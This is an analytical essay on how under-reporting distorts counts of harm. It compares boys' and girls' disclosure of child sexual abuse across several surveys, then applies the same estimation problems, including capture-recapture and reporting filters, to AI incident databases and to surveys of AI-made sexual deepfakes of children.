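*Child sexual abuse is largely hidden from the adult society* (Priebe and Svedin, 2008) analysed anonymous questionnaires that 4,339 Swedish students, aged 18 on average, completed at school. Under a broad definition that included abuse by other young people, 65% of the girls and 23% of the boys had experienced abuse. Among those who answered a follow-up question about disclosure, 81% of girls and 69% of boys had told someone.

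The true gap in disclosure between girls and boys could be much larger than the measured one, or almost zero, because 17% of the girls and 46% of the boys who had experienced abuse skipped the question about whether they had told anyone. They left very few questions on other subjects blank, so many were probably avoiding this one. If none of those who skipped it had told anyone, the disclosure rates would be 67% for girls and 38% for boys. If all of them had, the rates would be 85% and 83%.

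The table compares the Swedish results with those from Finland and with the survey of adults that Karsna and Cain analysed. "Authority" means the police or social services in Sweden, the police in England and Wales, and in Finland also school nurses and school social workers.

| Survey | Told no one: female | Told no one: male | Authority knew: female | Authority knew: male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
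| Sweden, students | 19% | 31% | 7% | 4% |
| Finland, pupils | 21% | 45% | 10% | 12% |
| England and Wales, adults | 53% | 71% | 9% | 4% |

The Finnish figures come from *Differences Between Girls and Boys in the Disclosure of Sexual Violence* (Hietamäki, Husso and colleagues, 2024), which combined national school surveys from 2008 and 2013. The gap in telling anyone appears only in the 2008 survey, in which 57% of boys and 21% of girls had told no one. In 2013, the figures were 25% and 22%. The boys' results come from just 47 answers in 2008 and 28 in 2013, and the questionnaire and participation also changed, so the researchers do not compare the two years. Still, the combined figure for boys, 45%, describes neither year well.

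In a later Swedish survey by Landberg, Svedin and Jonsson (2022), girls were also more likely than boys to have told someone. According to Bravehearts' *Research + Reform*, 54% of the students who had experienced abuse had told someone about their own age, but only 14% had told a professional. In Finland, the sexes differed mainly in whether they told other young people. About 68% of girls and 33% of boys had told a friend or sibling, while similar shares had told a parent (23% and 21%).

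### Reaching an authority

The gap between the sexes is less consistent in official reports. In Sweden, 7.3% of girls and 4.4% of boys had told an authority, a difference that could have been due to chance. In Finland, boys were slightly more likely than girls to have done so. Hietamäki and colleagues also cite a study of adults in which women were 2.4 times as likely as men to have told someone informally, but no more likely to have told an authority.

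Overall rates can understate the gap between girls and boys, however. Ten of the eleven Swedish boys whose cases reached an authority had experienced only non-contact abuse. For contact abuse, including the most severe cases, authorities knew of 74 of 1,128 girls (6.6%) but only one of 204 boys (0.5%). That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Correcting official counts with the overall rates would mean multiplying girls' cases by about 14 and boys' by about 23. For contact abuse alone, the factors would be about 15 and 204.

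Men also seem less likely to get help. *Disclosure, reporting and help seeking among child survivors of violence* (Pereira, Peterman and colleagues, 2020) analysed surveys of 13- to 17-year-olds in six countries and found that boys generally sought less help than girls, although the analysis had to combine physical and sexual violence. It cites an earlier analysis of seven countries, in which between 2.7% and 34% of women who disclosed sexual violence in childhood had received any services, compared with between 0.4% and 6.6% of men.

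### Answering the survey

The clearest sign that boys conceal more from interviewers comes from Barr and colleagues' study in Uganda, where boys and girls could also report abuse by marking a sad face on a sealed card. Among those who did, 21.5% of girls and no boys also reported it in the interview. The card was not a perfect standard, since the only two boys who reported abuse aloud did not clearly mark the sad face.

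Males who do disclose also leave more gaps in their answers. Age at first experience was missing for an average of 6.6% of males and 3.4% of females in the surveys of young people that Cagney and colleagues used to study it, a pattern similar to the skipped questions in Sweden. We can't tell from either result how many males had already falsely answered no, but both suggest that males find these questions harder to answer.

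### Experiences that men do not call abuse

*Accuracy of Adult Recollections of Childhood Victimization* (Widom and Morris, 1997) provides a more direct test by following up court cases from 1967 to 1971 in a metropolitan area of the American Midwest. About 20 years later, interviewers who did not know the study's purpose spoke to 1,196 people for two hours each. The analysis included 75 women and 19 men with court-documented sexual abuse, and a control group with no record of abuse or neglect.

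The interviewers asked whether each person had had any of a list of sexual experiences before the end of elementary school, then whether the person considered any of them sexual abuse. They asked separately about experiences with someone at least ten years older and experiences against the person's will.

| Answered yes | Women with a record | Women in control group | Men with a record | Men in control group |
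|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed experience | 68% | 45% | 42% | 45% |
| Considered any of them sexual abuse | 64% | 24% | 16% | 5% |
| Against their will | 55% | 17% | 16% | 3% |
| With someone at least ten years older | 40% | 8% | 0% | 3% |

Among people with a record of abuse, 51 women described a listed experience and 48 considered it abuse. Eight men described one, but only three considered it abuse. A question that uses the word "abuse" would therefore miss most of these men but few of these women.

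The wording had a similar effect on the sex ratio in the whole sample. About 48% of women and 46% of men described a listed experience, a ratio of nearly one to one. But 34% of women and 11% of men considered any of it abuse, a ratio of more than three to one.

The first ratio is unreliable because the list set no conditions about age or consent. Widom and Morris think it included a lot of ordinary behaviour between playmates, and men with a record were no more likely than other men to say yes to it. If the control group had experienced no abuse, the list would have a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 55% for men. These add up to less than 100%, so the correction formula cannot produce a meaningful result. A useful question therefore needs to specify age, force or consent as well as use neutral wording.

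Labelling probably isn't the whole explanation. None of the 19 men described an experience with a much older person, although they could have done so without calling it abuse. If most perpetrators in the court cases were adults, many of these men must have forgotten or concealed what happened. The sample is too small to say much more. The 16% represents three men, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 40%.

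### Possible reasons for the difference

Widom and Morris suggest that boys may learn to see early sexual experiences as part of growing up, but embarrassment could also explain their data. In England and Wales, men who had told no one about the abuse were only slightly more likely than women who had told no one to say they hadn't known it was wrong, so not knowing explains little of why men disclose less.

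Shame about not living up to ideas of masculinity may matter more. In Priebe and Svedin's study, 40% of boys on vocational courses had told no one, compared with 24% of those on academic courses. The association remained after adjustment for other factors, but there was none for girls. Priebe and Svedin note that many vocational courses are mostly male, which could make disclosure harder. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the number of boys on a course made the difference, and students on the two kinds of course may differ in other ways.

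Priebe and Svedin also cite interviews in which men and boys said they feared being thought gay, becoming an offender, or being seen as a future one. The Finnish results fit the first fear, since 56% of boys told no one when the perpetrator was male, compared with 27% when she was female. But girls were also less likely to tell when the perpetrator was of their own sex (46% told no one when she was female, compared with 21% when he was male), so the fear may not be specific to boys. Only 23 boys had a male perpetrator. The two rates for boys also combine to about 36%, rather than the 45% given for all boys, so some answers are probably missing from the comparison.

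In the Swedish data, boys were less likely than girls to disclose abuse, whatever the circumstances, and strangers were responsible for nearly the same share of cases for both sexes. This suggests that differences in the kinds of abuse they experience do not fully explain the gap in disclosure.

| Swedish students who told no one | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator was a stranger | 13% | 23% |
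| Perpetrator was a friend or acquaintance | 25% | 38% |
| Non-contact abuse | 5% | 22% |
| Contact abuse | 18% | 31% |
| Most severe category | 26% | 38% |

Differences in perpetrator or severity therefore explain little of the Swedish gap. They could matter more in Finland, where 97% of girls but only 31% of boys said the perpetrator was male. The Finnish survey also asked about sexual advances from, or sexual activity with, anyone at least five years older, but not whether it was unwanted. Some boys may have told no one because they did not see the experience as something to disclose.

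Another possibility is that services designed mainly for women put men off. Among the Swedish students, 2.8% of boys had told a professional, compared with 9.4% of girls. In interviews that Priebe and Svedin cite, men abused by women worried that health workers would think they should have welcomed the abuse. Disclosures to professionals affect official counts more, because 34% of them led to a report, compared with 4% of disclosures to other people. But these studies did not compare places with different services, so they can't show whether better services for men would close the gap.

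### Fewer abused men, or fewer who tell

The ratio of women to men varies widely between sources. The table lists court records first, then surveys and earlier pooled estimates, and finally Cagney and colleagues' estimate, which adjusts for survey mode.

| Source | Women and girls | Men and boys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widom and Morris, court cases followed up | 75 people | 19 people | 3.9 |
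| England and Wales, private tablet | 13.9% | 4.1% | 3.4 |
| Swedish students, anonymous questionnaire | 64.8% | 22.7% | 2.9 |
| Stoltenborgh and colleagues, worldwide | 18.0% | 7.6% | 2.4 |
| Australia, telephone | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.0 |
| UNICEF, worldwide | 1 in 8 | 1 in 11 | 1.4 |
| Systematic review of 2026, worldwide | 12.4% | 10.0% | 1.2 |
| Cagney and colleagues, worldwide | 18.9% | 14.8% | 1.3 |

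Official records can considerably exaggerate the ratio of female to male victims. Combining the survey's prevalence figures for England and Wales with the shares of women and men who had told the police gives a ratio of nearly eight to one among those who had, more than double the ratio in the survey.

The newer estimates probably have lower ratios partly because they use more surveys from poorer countries, so better methods for reducing concealment probably don't explain the whole decline in the table. In Cagney and colleagues' results, the ratio is 1.6 in high-income countries and 1.2 in sub-Saharan Africa. The adjustment for survey mode can't explain the low ratios at the bottom of the table, because UNICEF and the 2026 review reached similar ratios without it. The adjustment may have changed the ratio very little, since its evidence came mainly from women.

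Cagney and colleagues cite high-quality surveys in Asia, the Pacific and several Balkan countries in which boys' rates matched or exceeded girls'. In the Cambodian survey that Pereira and colleagues used, about 6% of boys and 6% of girls aged 13 to 17 had experienced sexual violence, even though interviewers asked face to face. These results make it hard to argue that girls always experience more abuse, though they don't show that the sexes are equal elsewhere.

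The global model also estimates opposite gaps between the sexes in neighbouring countries. It estimates that 9.3% of women and 27.7% of men in Bangladesh experienced abuse, compared with 30.8% of women and 13.5% of men in India. In both countries, the uncertainty intervals for the two sexes do not overlap. Differences between the surveys seem at least as likely to explain the reversal as a real difference between the countries.

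More surveys of men would help settle this. Cagney and colleagues found 64 countries and territories with data on women but not men, and none with data on men alone. The imbalance may be partly due to where they looked, because two of their three databases cover violence against women.

If men experience as much abuse as women but tell less, more private methods should narrow the gap in reported rates. In Uganda the ratio fell from 16 in interviews to 1.3 on the cards, and in Tanzania the list experiment removed the gap in physical partner violence. But the ratio was 2.9 in Sweden's anonymous questionnaire and 3.4 on private tablets in England and Wales, both higher than in Australia's telephone interviews. Men in those countries may conceal abuse even in private, may not recognise it, or may have experienced less of it. There is fairly good evidence that men tell less, but it doesn't show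 that they experience as much abuse as women.

### How low men's sensitivity would have to be

It is possible to calculate how much concealment equal rates would require. If nobody says yes by mistake, the true rates for men and women are equal when:

male sensitivity = female sensitivity × observed male rate ÷ observed female rate

If 85% of women who were abused disclose it in a survey, roughly as in the follow-ups by Williams and by Goodman and colleagues, the true rate for women would be 43.9% in Australia and 16.4% in England and Wales. The table shows the true rate for men under different assumptions about what share of abused men disclose it.

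| Assumed male sensitivity | True rate for men, Australia | True rate for men, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22.1% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 31.3% | 6.8% |
| 43% | 43.7% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 75.2% | 16.4% |

If men and women were sexually abused as children at equal rates, the share of abused men who disclosed it would have to be about 43% in the Australian survey and 25% in the one from England and Wales. The same share can't hold in both surveys, because 25% would mean that three quarters of Australian men had been abused. If only 50% of abused women disclosed it, as the New Zealand interviews suggest, the shares for men would have to be 25% and 15%.

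The available measurements are too imprecise to show which assumption is right. Widom and Morris's list of experiences had a sensitivity of 68% for women and 42% for men. Correcting the Australian rates with these values gives 55% for women and 45% for men. But the male sensitivity is based on only 19 men, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 67%. The corrected rate for men could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 93%, or from about half the women's rate to far above it.

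Using the share of men who considered their experience abuse would be worse, because dividing 18.8% by 15.8% gives an impossible prevalence of 119%. The Australian survey did not ask people to classify their experience as abuse, and it also covered abuse at older ages, so there is no good reason to expect the same sensitivity. The Ugandan interview had a sensitivity of zero, so we can't divide by it, and the Tanzanian list experiment was not about childhood abuse.

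A follow-up study would need about 380 men with documented abuse to estimate a sensitivity near 43% to within five percentage points. That is twenty times as many as Widom and Morris had. Even then, the result might not apply to men whose abuse nobody had discovered.

### Separate corrections for separate groups

Official counts need one correction for abuse that was never reported to the police and another for abuse that was not disclosed in the survey. In England and Wales, the survey implies that police reports should be multiplied by about 11 for women and 25 for men. If only 85% of affected women and 43% of affected men disclosed abuse in the survey, and none of the others had told the police, these factors rise to about 13 and 58. The factor for men is then more than four times the factor for women, up from a little over twice.

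Researchers should therefore estimate both the reporting rate and the survey's sensitivity separately for any group likely to disclose differently, not just for each sex. In the Swedish data, disclosure also differed greatly by severity, and these differences were not the same for boys and girls.

Estimates for smaller groups are less certain, though. The factor of 204 for Swedish boys who experienced contact abuse depends on a single reported case, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 37 to 8,000. Pooling boys with girls would give a much more precise factor of about 18, which is outside that interval and almost certainly too low for boys. When a group has too little data for its own correction, it is more honest to report a wide range than to borrow a precise factor from another group. The same applies to AI harms that men and women may disclose differently, such as sexual deepfakes.

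## AI incident databases and the overlap between them

Public incident databases, compiled mostly from news reports, are the closest equivalent to official records of harm from AI. Abuse researchers can compare police figures with surveys of the same population, but anyone working only from the AI databases has to infer what is missing by looking at how cases are added or how much the databases overlap.

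### How the two main databases collect cases

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit links, mostly to news articles but sometimes to legal filings or academic papers. Editors then decide whether each one describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors had come across an article and passed it on. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most submitters had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former editors of the database.

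The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses the news service Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that describe the same event. Language models then pick out "incidents", in which AI led to harm, and "hazards", in which it could plausibly lead to harm.

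| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects cases | Contributors and editors | Software and language models |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Latest size | About 1,600 incidents (end of July 2026) | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (start of December 2026) |

The figure of 1,600 is approximate because it comes from incident numbers, which had reached 1618 when *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) described the latest additions. The latest total on the OECD's *AIM* page includes both incidents and hazards. If hazards still make up 37% of entries, as they did in spring, the monitor now holds about 12,400 incidents.

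### What one entry stands for

The OECD monitor has far more entries, but this doesn't mean it covers that much more harm. The hazards it lists for 1 December 2026 include three that had harmed no one: a forecast of collapsing asset prices, a credit agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre into orbit.

The monitor also splits single events into several entries. It processes news in a moving four-day window, so it may treat articles published further apart as reports of separate events. Coverage of one incident often continues for months or years, as an accident leads to a lawsuit and later a feature article. Two entries for 1 December seem to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them also covers an unrelated test in Britain. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 OECD entries for 2025 that matched their search for chatbot conversations about self-harm.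 After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but one of its entries can stand for many harms. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that there is no obvious way to divide some events into separate incidents. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could count that as one incident or as one for each family. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the same false answer raises the same problem. The editors also record some harms to society as a whole, such as those from recommendation systems, but these harms may not be visible in any one person's life.

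Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right for common harms, as long as the analyst leaves out hazards. The bound is less reliable for rare harms, because many entries record unconfirmed allegations, and a few mistaken allegations could outnumber the real cases.

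### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter a database. The table applies invented pass rates to two kinds of harm, starting with 100,000 cases of each. Each rate is a share of the cases that passed all the earlier filters.

| Filter | What has to happen | Injuries from robotaxis | Loans wrongly refused by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
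| Detection | The harm is noticeable | 100% (100,000 left) | 50% (50,000 left) |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 90% (90,000) | 10% (5,000) |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 100% (90,000) | 50% (2,500) |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | 80% (72,000) | 5% (125) |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 70% (50,400) | 20% (25) |
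| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 100% (50,400) | 80% (20) |

Every rate for refused loans is at least 5%, yet only one case in 5,000 reaches the database. The correction factor would be about 2 for robotaxi injuries and 5,000 for refused loans. The database would show about 2,500 robotaxi injuries for every refused loan, even though the two harms were equally common.

If each of the first five rates for loans were 50% higher, 152 cases would get through instead of 20. An analyst who knew every rate fairly well could therefore be wrong about the total by a factor of seven or eight.

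A database's staff can do little about most of this loss. If they found every published report of a refused loan, the number of entries would rise from 20 to 100. If lenders instead told every refused applicant that a model had made the decision, and the other rates stayed the same, the number of entries would rise to 200.

An abuse survey avoids most of these filters because victims usually know that something happened and can report it without a surviving record or an interested journalist. In the studies described earlier, roughly 50% to 90% of victims did report it. A survey about refused loans would do much worse because the first two filters would still apply. At the invented rates, only 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants would know they had anything to report.

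Companies often know more about AI harms than victims do, but they have reasons not to disclose them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a company's written account of a harm could become evidence against it in court. He says companies and governments have not joined in collecting and sharing cases as he hoped they would when he founded the AI Incident Database. Many companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes. Legal risk probably both limits and adds to the public record, since it discourages companies from documenting harms but also leads to lawsuits that journalists can write about.

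### Who and what is missing

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also shows how the filters favour visible harms. It includes no accounts from children themselves. Sexualised depiction is the main harm to the individual child in 316 incidents and addiction or compulsive use in 79, but the researchers warn against concluding that the first is four times as common. A fake image that spreads through a school can lead to a complaint, a police inquiry and a news story, whereas harms that develop slowly seldom produce anything to report.

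In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, another public collection reviewed by people. They note that both collections define an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude harms that build up over time.

Selection may also affect who appears to be harmed. In most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied, the people harmed had not used the AI system. An earlier analysis they cite, of AI incidents in general, found that most harm fell on the user. The difference could be real, since people use generative AI to impersonate others and to make fake images of them. But a deepfake of a politician is also much more likely to make the news than bad advice a user received in private.

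Press attention varies widely even among recorded incidents. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed had between one and 58 media reports each, with an average of about five. Only 48 had an official response from a developer, a deployer or another party. The researchers also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI receive more substantial responses than individual users do. If publicity and official responses help a case get noticed, cases with powerful victims may be easier to find.

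Coverage also depends on language and location. The study of children's incidents relied on sources that mostly use English-language reporting, and it did not record where incidents happened. A search that Atherton made for the AI Incident Database gives some idea of what such sources miss. After reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, he worked backwards through local media, looking for incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Similar searches elsewhere would presumably find many more, although the election may have made Kosovo unusual.

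### A test case: wrongful arrests

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework for learning from such incomplete records. The analyst begins with a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then by expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

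The answer falls into one of four categories, depending on whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Any question that the data can't settle is "unclassifiable". To judge whether the data can settle a question, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means there is a 95% chance that the true value is between half and twice the estimate. If the harm estimates for two years each have a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, so harm could appear to double without having increased.

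One of their questions is how many people in the United States the police wrongly arrest each year after a false facial recognition match. They used a language model to find entries about such arrests in the AI Incident Database, and compared these with cases documented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 6 | 6 |
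| Estimated arrests in those entries | 6 | 15 to 71 |
| Cases documented by the ACLU | 2 | 2 |

The number of arrests in the database rose by a factor of at least two and a half, but neither the number of entries nor the ACLU's count changed. Someone could use the same records to argue either that the problem was growing quickly or that it was stable.

Exposure is almost as uncertain. In 2020, 54 of 268 sampled cities used facial recognition. Extrapolating from 2020 and earlier years, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 20% to 41% of jurisdictions used it in 2024. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police, who make most of them. The researchers call the question unclassifiable, which seems the only defensible answer.

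The database's count for 2024 was also incomplete. Between May and July 2026, after Mengesha and colleagues had copied the database, its editors added the August 2024 arrest of a Florida man and the 2021 arrest of a Maryland woman. A case can take years to pass all six filters, so counts for the most recent years will usually be too low.

### Estimating the total from two databases

An analyst can apply the earlier formula for repeated interviews to two databases by multiplying their case counts together and dividing by the number of cases that appear in both.

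For wrongful arrests in 2022, the AI Incident Database had six cases and the ACLU had two. With so few cases, the estimated total depends almost entirely on how many appear in both sources. It would be six if both of the ACLU's cases were also in the database, twelve if only one was, and undefined if neither was.

More cases would reduce the role of chance, but, as with the interviews, the method assumes that every case is real and that the two counts are independent. Both databases must also cover the same harms, places and period, and the analyst must recognise when two entries describe the same case.

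The databases differ in coverage because the AI Incident Database accepts near harms, while the OECD puts potential harms in a separate category. Matching entries between databases is also hard. When Mengesha and colleagues asked three people to decide which entries described injuries or damage from self-driving vehicles, their average agreement (kappa) was only 0.56. Deciding whether two vague entries describe the same accident may be no easier.

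The most serious problem is that the databases are not independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the databases' sources probably overlap substantially. Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harms in a year and the news covers 500 of them. Contributors to the first database find 40% of the covered cases, and software for the second finds 80%. If they search independently, the databases will contain 200 and 400 cases, with 160 in common. The estimated total is then 200 × 400 ÷ 160, or 500, which is only the number of harms the news covered.

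The calculation correctly estimates that the news covered 500 harms, but it leaves out the other 9,500, which had no chance of entering either database. The estimate would still be 500 if the true total were 1,000 or a million. In terms of the six filters, comparing two news databases can correct for cases lost at the capture stage, but not for cases lost before anyone published a report.

Even 500 is a best case. The table shows how other common problems would change the estimate.

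| Situation | First database | Second database | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches of the same news | 200 | 400 | 160 | 500 |
| Major stories are more likely to enter both databases | 200 | 400 | 170 | 471 |
| The analyst fails to recognise 40 of the 160 matches | 200 | 400 | 120 | 667 |
| The second database contains 100 duplicates | 200 | 500 | 160 | 625 |

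Missed matches and duplicates raise the estimate, while the preference for major stories lowers it. These errors may partly cancel out and produce a believable figure, but they are unrelated to the harms that never reached the news.

Some apparently separate databases draw on the same source. MIT's incident tracker applies a language model to reports from the AI Incident Database, so every case in the tracker is also in that database. Applying the formula to the two would give a total equal to the size of the AI Incident Database, as if no cases were missing from it.

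Published studies often leave out the figures needed for even a flawed estimate. The study of children's incidents, for example, took 1,143 cases from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database, after excluding duplicates. The formula requires the number of cases found in more than one database, so researchers who merge databases should say how many duplicates they removed. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of estimate among the ideas they take from epidemiology, but they use the database counts only as a minimum.

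### Adding a third list

With three lists, an analyst no longer has to assume that all of them are independent. Each known case is on one list, two lists or all three, which gives seven possible combinations. A statistical model can use the number of cases in each combination to estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other, and then predict how many cases are on none of them.

The third list has to come from a different kind of source. Adding another news database to the example would still give an estimate of 500. Suppose instead that a regulator receives complaints about 3% of all 10,000 harms, whether or not they reach the news. It would have 300 cases. The two news databases contain 440 different cases between them, and about 13 of these should also be among the complaints. The analyst can allow for the dependence between the news databases by treating them as one list:

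440 × 300 ÷ 13.2 = 10,000

This recovers the true total, but the overlap is now so small that chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 8 cases would give an estimate of 16,500, and an overlap of 20 would give 6,600. Two databases that use the same news would give an estimate that varies much less, but it would be wrong.

Complaints and news may not be independent either. Journalists look for people who have complained, and people complain after reading about similar cases. A more flexible model allows for dependence between every pair of lists, but it splits the few shared cases into even smaller groups. It also must assume that the dependence between two lists is the same whether or not a case is on the third. With only three lists, this assumption can't be tested, because fitting the model already uses all seven counts.

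The best-known British use of this method is an estimate of modern slavery that the Home Office published in 2014. Its chief scientific adviser, Bernard Silverman, estimated that the UK had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The lists he used, from sources such as the police, charities and local authorities, named 2,744 people. Critics objected that few people were on more than one list and that the organisations refer victims to one another, so the total depended heavily on the choice of model. Victims whom no organisation could have found pose the same problem as AI harms that the news never covers.

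### Trends when attention changes

Mengesha and colleagues defend the use of trends by arguing that a constant bias cancels out. This argument holds only if the method of measurement stays the same, which it often doesn't in databases that depend on the news and on editors' interests.

The AI Incident Database gained 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026 and 148 between May and July, a rise of 37%. Without the entries about Kosovo, the second figure would be at most 133 and the rise no more than 23%. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Only about a third of the first 122 incidents added between May and July happened in those months, and a few date from 2020 or 2021. Counting incidents by when they happened avoids part of the problem, but the counts for recent periods are then too low because some incidents are reported late. The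 program that Mengesha and colleagues wrote to search the databases allows three months for late reports by default, which is far too short for some of the wrongful arrests.

A fairer comparison would use the same searches in the same languages for both periods and count only incidents added to the database within, say, a year of happening. This would correct for late reports and special projects such as the one on Kosovo, but not for changes in what journalists cover.

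The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. These shifts may partly reflect real changes in harm, but they probably have other causes too.

One possible remedy is to divide the number of incidents by the total amount of news about AI. According to the OECD's page, this share has fallen, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the monitor's data, describes it as stable. Neither result measures risk, because much AI news is about products, investment and politics. If those stories doubled while harms and their coverage stayed the same, the share could fall by almost half.

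Changes in attention can also raise or lower the count. Public attention generates extra reports, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also describes how individual failures get less coverage as they become routine. An invented citation in a court filing, for example, was probably bigger news when it was new. The paper's researchers suspect that this loss of coverage has a much larger effect than the extra reports.

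The report combines the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and company figures in an index of incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Its index of AI use grew about four and a half times a year, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. If the share of harms that enter the index also fell by 80%, the true rate of harm did not change, and if the share fell further, the true rate rose. A smaller fall would mean that AI became safer per use, but by less than the index suggests. An 80% fall in two years seems too large for deaths or major crashes, but more plausible for minor errors that journalists no longer find interesting.

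## Surveys that ask people about harm from AI

Surveys could fill many gaps in the incident databases. The surveys of AI harm closest to abuse research ask young people about sexual images faked with AI. The largest are part of Disrupting Harm, a project run by UNICEF (the United Nations agency for children), the campaign network ECPAT International and the police organisation INTERPOL. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates from these surveys that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within one year.

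### Fake sexual images of children

In each country, researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 from a random sample of households. Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026) reports that 1,029 children took part between November 2024 and March 2025, with a response rate of 53%. Interviewers asked most of the questions, but children entered their own answers to the sensitive ones on a tablet.

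UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) reports how often children in nine countries said certain things had happened to them in the past year. One item was "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Children could choose never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often, and the researchers counted every answer except "never" as a yes. The last column of the table shows the answers to another item, about someone sharing sexual images of the child without permission.

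| Country | Fake AI images | Estimated number of children | Images shared without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,300 | 3.4% |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,400 | 2.3% |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 501,700 | 2.8% |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 96,000 | 1.7% |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 179,600 | 1.6% |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,500 | 0.1% |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,200 | 0.5% |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,300 | 0.2% |
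| Montenegro | 0.4% | 200 | 0.7% |

The average rate for AI images is 2.0%, and the estimates add up to about 1.1 million children. Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86% of them, so the total depends mostly on three surveys. In Brazil, about 30 of the 993 children who answered said yes. Allowing only for chance, the true share could be from about 2.1% to 4.3%, or roughly 350,000 to 700,000 children. Accounting for the clustered sampling of households would widen the range. In Pakistan, the estimate of 280,000 children is based on about 12 yes answers.

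UNICEF's "at least" is justified only if the affected children who say no outnumber the unaffected children who say yes by mistake. Safe Online is more cautious in one respect, noting that the Brazilian survey was not intended to measure prevalence. Safe Online expects the results to be too low because children often don't disclose abuse, but it doesn't discuss children who say yes by mistake.

A Spanish survey found a much higher rate. The charity Save the Children surveyed more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 21, and one in five said that someone had used AI to make nude images of them (Euronews, 2025). Careless answers are unlikely to explain such a high figure, because even if careless respondents said yes half the time, two fifths of the sample would have had to answer carelessly. Differences in the question or the sample could matter more. The Spanish respondents were older, and may have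 been thinking of several years rather than one.

Even the lower figures are far above the number of publicly recorded cases. The nine surveys imply that one kind of harm affected 1.1 million children in a single year, compared with the 1,331 incidents of every kind in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a correction factor, because one incident can involve many children.

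Reports by children themselves are also rare, though increasing. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from Report Remove, a British service for young people whose sexual images may be online. The service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The rate of these reports has more than doubled, but part of the increase may come from more children using the service.

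### Results by sex, and whom children told

Safe Online found that 19% of the Brazilian children had experienced at least one of nine forms of abuse involving technology, with no significant difference between girls and boys. It doesn't report results by sex for AI images, and only about 30 children answered yes to that question, too few for a meaningful comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% of girls and 2% of boys, for example, researchers would need about 1,140 girls and 1,140 boys, more than twice as many as took part in Brazil. The nine surveys combined would be large enough to detect such a difference.

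The project's interviews give a very different impression from its surveys of who is affected. Researchers held long interviews with about 100 young people who had experienced this kind of abuse, of whom 90 were women or girls and 10 were men or boys. In Brazil, researchers found participants through social workers, schools, health services and social media, and eight of the nine were female. Interviews can help explain how abuse happens, but they can't show the ratio of girls to boys among victims because people have to come forward to take part. UNICEF Innocenti notes that people more often minimise the abuse of boys, which may help explain why so few men and boys came forward.

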